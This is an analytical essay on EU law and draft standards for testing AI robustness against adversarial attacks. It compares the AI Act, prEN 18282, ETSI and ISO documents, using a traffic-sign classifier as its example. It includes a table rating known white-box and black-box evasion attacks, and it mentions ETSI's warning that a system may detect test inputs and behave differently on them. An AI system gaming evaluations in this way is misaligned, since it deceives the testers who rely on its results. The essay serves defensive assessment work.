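The duty applies to the whole AI system and falls on the "provider", the company that markets the system under its own name. If a firm builds a traffic-management system around the sign classifier, it is responsible for how well the complete system resists attacks, including the cropping, the filters and any query limit. A white-box test of the classifier alone would be useful evidence but would not cover those parts.

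The classifier's supplier must still agree in writing with the firm on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply. The Omnibus adds breaches of this rule to the offences that can lead to fines. Technical access could reasonably include the weights, but the regulation does not specify this, and a supplier might offer only a test account.

Anyone who publishes a component under a free and open-source licence is exempt from this rule, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The exemption hardly matters for white-box testing, because the firm can download the weights. It matters more for poisoning, because the publisher does not have to explain where the training images came from.

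When a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the customer becomes the new provider, and the original provider must give it targeted technical access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may change its system in this way. The web service's operator could probably avoid the duty by adding one sentence to its terms of use that prohibits such changes.

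### What counts as proof of compliance

Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, provided the EU has published a reference to the scheme for this purpose. The presumption applies only to the requirements the certificate covers. If the certificate doesn't cover how the system responds to altered images, the provider must show separately that the system resists adversarial inputs.

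The Omnibus also adds to the AI Act a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. A high-risk system that meets that law's essential requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the product's EU declaration of conformity covers them. Since the manufacturer issues this declaration, a buyer should check whether it mentions adversarial inputs.

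Often nobody outside the company checks the system. The Omnibus lists the systems for which independent assessment bodies can apply to be designated, and the only Annex III uses on that list are biometric. The provider of the traffic-management system would therefore assess its own system. For AI inside other products, the European Union says manufacturers can keep relying on harmonised standards instead of an outside assessment where the law for that product allows it. The wording of those standards matters a lot because the provider may be the only one applying them.

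### The draft European standard

Most of the detail missing from Article 15(5) should come from prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Its contents list includes clauses on "attacker knowledge assumptions" for adversarial testing, "acceptance criteria", choosing relevant attacks, red-team testing, and the events in a system's life that trigger testing.

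The free preview of the draft contains the introduction and many of the definitions but not the text of these clauses. Germany's standards institute, DIN, sells the full version for €149.80 or more, according to its catalogue page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The preview does not show whether a provider must test against a white-box attacker or only document which attacker it assumed.

In the contents list, the clause on attacker knowledge shares page 38 with three others, and the one on acceptance criteria shares page 39 with the start of the next chapter. Neither can fill a page, which is a small clue that they probably don't contain anything as detailed as the Common Criteria points table, or separate minimum accuracies for different types of product.

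The draft's definitions affect which attacks a provider has to consider. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which may not describe a large sticker on a stop sign. Its definition of model evasion has no such limit, so the sticker should still count as model evasion.

Confidentiality attacks include copying a model through its answers. However, the draft standard prEN 18282 leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, presumably including break-ins at the server that stores the weights. A provider that assumes a black-box attacker would therefore rely on protections outside prEN 18282 to make that assumption true. An assessor would have to read the evidence for those protections together with the evidence produced under prEN 18282.

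The introduction also allows a provider to use alternative measures if a technique is "not reasonably attainable", as long as it justifies them in the technical documentation. CEN and CENELEC sensibly caution that the measures do not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. Compliance with the standard would therefore not give a buyer proof of robustness, or even of a particular score in an attack test.

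### After the enquiry

CEN and CENELEC sent the draft to their national members for comment in May 2026, and the German enquiry closed on 15 July. The CEN and CENELEC catalogue still lists the draft at the enquiry stage, with no outcome, and gives a publication date of 12 January 2027.

The comments may not affect the first edition. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) described an exceptional measure to speed up AI standards, which allows them to skip the final vote after a positive enquiry and leave the comments for the next version. If they apply this to prEN 18282, they could publish a weak clause on attacker knowledge unchanged even if someone objected to it in June.

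Publication alone would not give the standard legal effect either, because providers get a presumption of conformity only after the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal. The Commission announced the first such citation for quality management of high-risk AI on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. That standard, EN 18286, is separate from the cybersecurity standard.

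Providers could therefore face the duty before they have a standard to follow. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. The final regulation sets fixed dates instead. If prEN 18282 is late, a provider in December 2027 would have to decide for itself which attackers are "appropriate to the relevant circumstances".

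A non-governmental organisation has also criticised how these standards are made. In July 2025 it complained that private bodies were designing rules with far-reaching effects, and that the Commission had not done enough to make the process transparent and inclusive. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case in November 2026 without finding maladministration. Two days later, the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The complaint concerns AI standards in general, but the missing text on attacker knowledge is a good example of the problem.

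### Adapting the Common Criteria to AI

The working group behind the Common Criteria standards started a project in February 2026 to adapt them to AI functions. The planned document, ISO/IEC AWI 26160, will contain notes on applying the existing assurance requirements to AI and on the individual steps in the evaluators' handbook. ISO/IEC are also considering a new class of security functional requirements for AI. Developers use security functional requirements to specify the claims in a security target.

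Both parts could help with the sign classifier. The author of its security target now has to devise the wording for a claim such as "correct labels for slightly altered pictures". A ready-made requirement could have blanks for the perturbation set and the minimum accuracy, so that nobody could leave them out. The notes for evaluators could explain when a laboratory should ask for the weights, or how it should estimate the number of queries an outsider needs. It is not yet known whether the two parts will include this material.

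AWI stands for "approved work item", an early stage, and publication is probably years away. The related project on a points table for image recognition, ISO/IEC 25959, was further along in March 2026. The two would work best together, because evaluators need both a clear promise to test and a points table to rate attacks on it.

### ETSI's baseline and its catalogue of attacks

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and information technology, has already finished a standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). It sets out 13 principles for the whole life of an AI system, from design to disposal. Principle 3 covers evaluating threats and managing risks, and principle 9 covers appropriate testing and evaluation.

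The standard is 16 pages, and principle 9 takes up a page at most. No principle is specifically about the attacker's knowledge or query budget. ETSI describes the principles as high-level, and a separate document, TS 104 216, gives guidance on checking whether a system follows them. The standard seems a reasonable starting point for a company that has never thought about AI security. It would be a poor basis for comparing two sign classifiers, because each supplier could meet the principles while assuming a different attacker.

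ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066, 2024) is much more specific but less authoritative, because it is a technical report that describes methods and imposes no requirements. It sorts attacks on models into those that need full knowledge of the model and those that need none, and rates each for computing effort, query efficiency and the quality of the altered inputs.

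| Attack | Knowledge needed | Computational efficiency | Query efficiency | Quality of the altered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Gradient Sign Method (a single gradient step) | Full | High | High | Low |
| PGD | Full | Low | High | Medium |
| Carlini/Wagner (searches for a very small change) | Full | Low | Low | Very high |
| ZOO | None | Low | Medium | High |
| Boundary Attack | None | Low | Low | Medium |
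| Square Attack | None | Medium | Low | Medium |

The catalogue gives a laboratory a useful first list of attacks, but its ratings can mislead. ETSI rates ZOO as more query-efficient than Square Attack, while Rajhans and Khawarev found the opposite in their test on the phishing detector. A laboratory should therefore not choose its black-box attack from the ratings alone.

Some attackers also fall between the two categories, such as a thief with a similar model but no access to the product, or a customer who knows the architecture but not the weights. The most useful entry for such attackers is the surrogate model, on which a tester can run any full-knowledge attack.

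ETSI suggest that a database of adversarial inputs is worthwhile, because inputs that fool one model often fool another. This makes sense as a low-effort first check, but it cannot replace adaptive attacks designed for the product. ETSI also warn testers to check that the system has not learned to recognise the test inputs and behave differently on them, much as a car might detect an emissions test.

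The report also covers when to stop testing. One measure is neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the tests have activated. A tester should not treat high coverage as evidence of robustness. ETSI's reference list includes a 2019 paper by Dong and colleagues, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*.

TR 104 066 covers only the machine-learning component and does not cover testing of the assembled system. Article 15(5) focuses on the whole system, so the traffic-management firm could use the report's methods on the classifier but would need further tests for the complete system.

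### National schemes

National certification bodies can already certify products that contain learned components under the Common Criteria, as they do for phones with biometric unlocking. The security target and any protection profile define the assumed attacker, but the general rules do not require these documents to mention the model's weights.

Some countries also have schemes specifically for AI, but not all of these certify products. In 2021, the French testing laboratory LNE introduced a certificate for the processes a company uses to design, develop, evaluate and maintain AI. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security published AIC4, a catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services, in the same year. An auditor uses it to report on a provider's controls but does not issue a security certificate.

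A buyer could learn from either scheme that a supplier works carefully, but not whether a particular version of the sign classifier withstood a particular attacker. The buyer should therefore ask for the robustness tests behind the result.

### The requirements side by side

"Not public" means the document has a clause on the subject, but the free preview omits its text. "Open" means the project has not settled the question.

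| | AI Act, Article 15(5) | prEN 18282 | ISO/IEC 26160 | ETSI EN 304 223 | ETSI TR 104 066 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, applies from December 2027 | Draft | Early project | Adopted in December 2025 | Guidance only |
| Must the supplier state the attacker's reach? | No, beyond "unauthorised third parties" | Not public; there are clauses on operating circumstances | Open | No principle specifically on this | No |
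| The attacker's knowledge? | No | Not public | Open | No principle specifically on this | No, but it sorts attacks by knowledge |
| The query budget? | No | No clause of its own | Open | No principle specifically on this | No, but it rates query efficiency |
| Is white-box testing compulsory? | No | Not public | Open | No principle specifically on this | No |
| Is there a pass mark? | No | Not public | Open; the AVA_VAN levels exist already | No principle specifically on this | No, only criteria for when to stop |
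| Who checks? | Often the provider itself | The same as for the Act | A laboratory and a certification body | Depends on who uses it; TS 104 216 gives guidance | Nobody |

Of the five, only the Common Criteria project would build on a system in which an independent laboratory always tests the product.

### Flexible or fixed requirements?

CEN and CENELEC argue for flexibility in the introduction to prEN 18282, saying that security techniques for AI are still changing and are more mature for some types of system than for others. Requiring a robustness proof, for example, would exclude many models for which nobody can yet compute one. If a standard prescribed a single attack, it would miss products that only an adaptive attack can break, and it might encourage suppliers to defend against the prescribed attack alone.

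The European Union makes the main arguments for more definite requirements in the recitals of the Omnibus. It says that companies need practical and reliable technical solutions, and that timely standards can strengthen legal certainty and reduce repeated testing. It also says that late standards have made the AI Act more burdensome than expected. A small supplier may well prefer a clear test to a general duty that an authority could interpret differently after an incident.

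Separating the description of the attacker, the choice of attacks and the pass mark makes the disagreement easier to settle. A pass mark without a fixed attacker would give providers an incentive to assume a weak one. Suppose a standard required a robust accuracy of at least 60% but let each provider choose the attacker. One provider assumes a black-box attacker and reports the sign classifier's 78%. Another uses the same model, assumes a white-box attacker and reports 52%. Only the first passes, although the second tested more carefully.

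Standards should therefore begin by settling how the attacker is described. A standard could require every provider to state the attacker's reach, knowledge and query budget, along with the other fields that must accompany a robustness figure. This would take little extra work, because providers must already know these things to run the test. The requirement would not depend on which attacks are currently the best, so CEN and CENELEC's argument about immature techniques hardly applies.

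The choice of attacks should stay flexible, because adaptive attacks have to differ from one defence to the next. But a provider that assesses itself has an incentive to choose attacks that are easy to withstand. Self-assessment is therefore the weakest part of the European arrangement for robustness claims. A provider that relies on a black-box result should at least have to publish its assumption about attacker access so that others can challenge it.

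Standards do not need to set a general pass mark yet. The acceptable failure rate is quite different for a service that sorts holiday photographs and a system that controls traffic, and a single pass mark for both would probably protect nobody. Standards for particular products could set their own later, as the biometric schemes did when they tightened their limits over several years.
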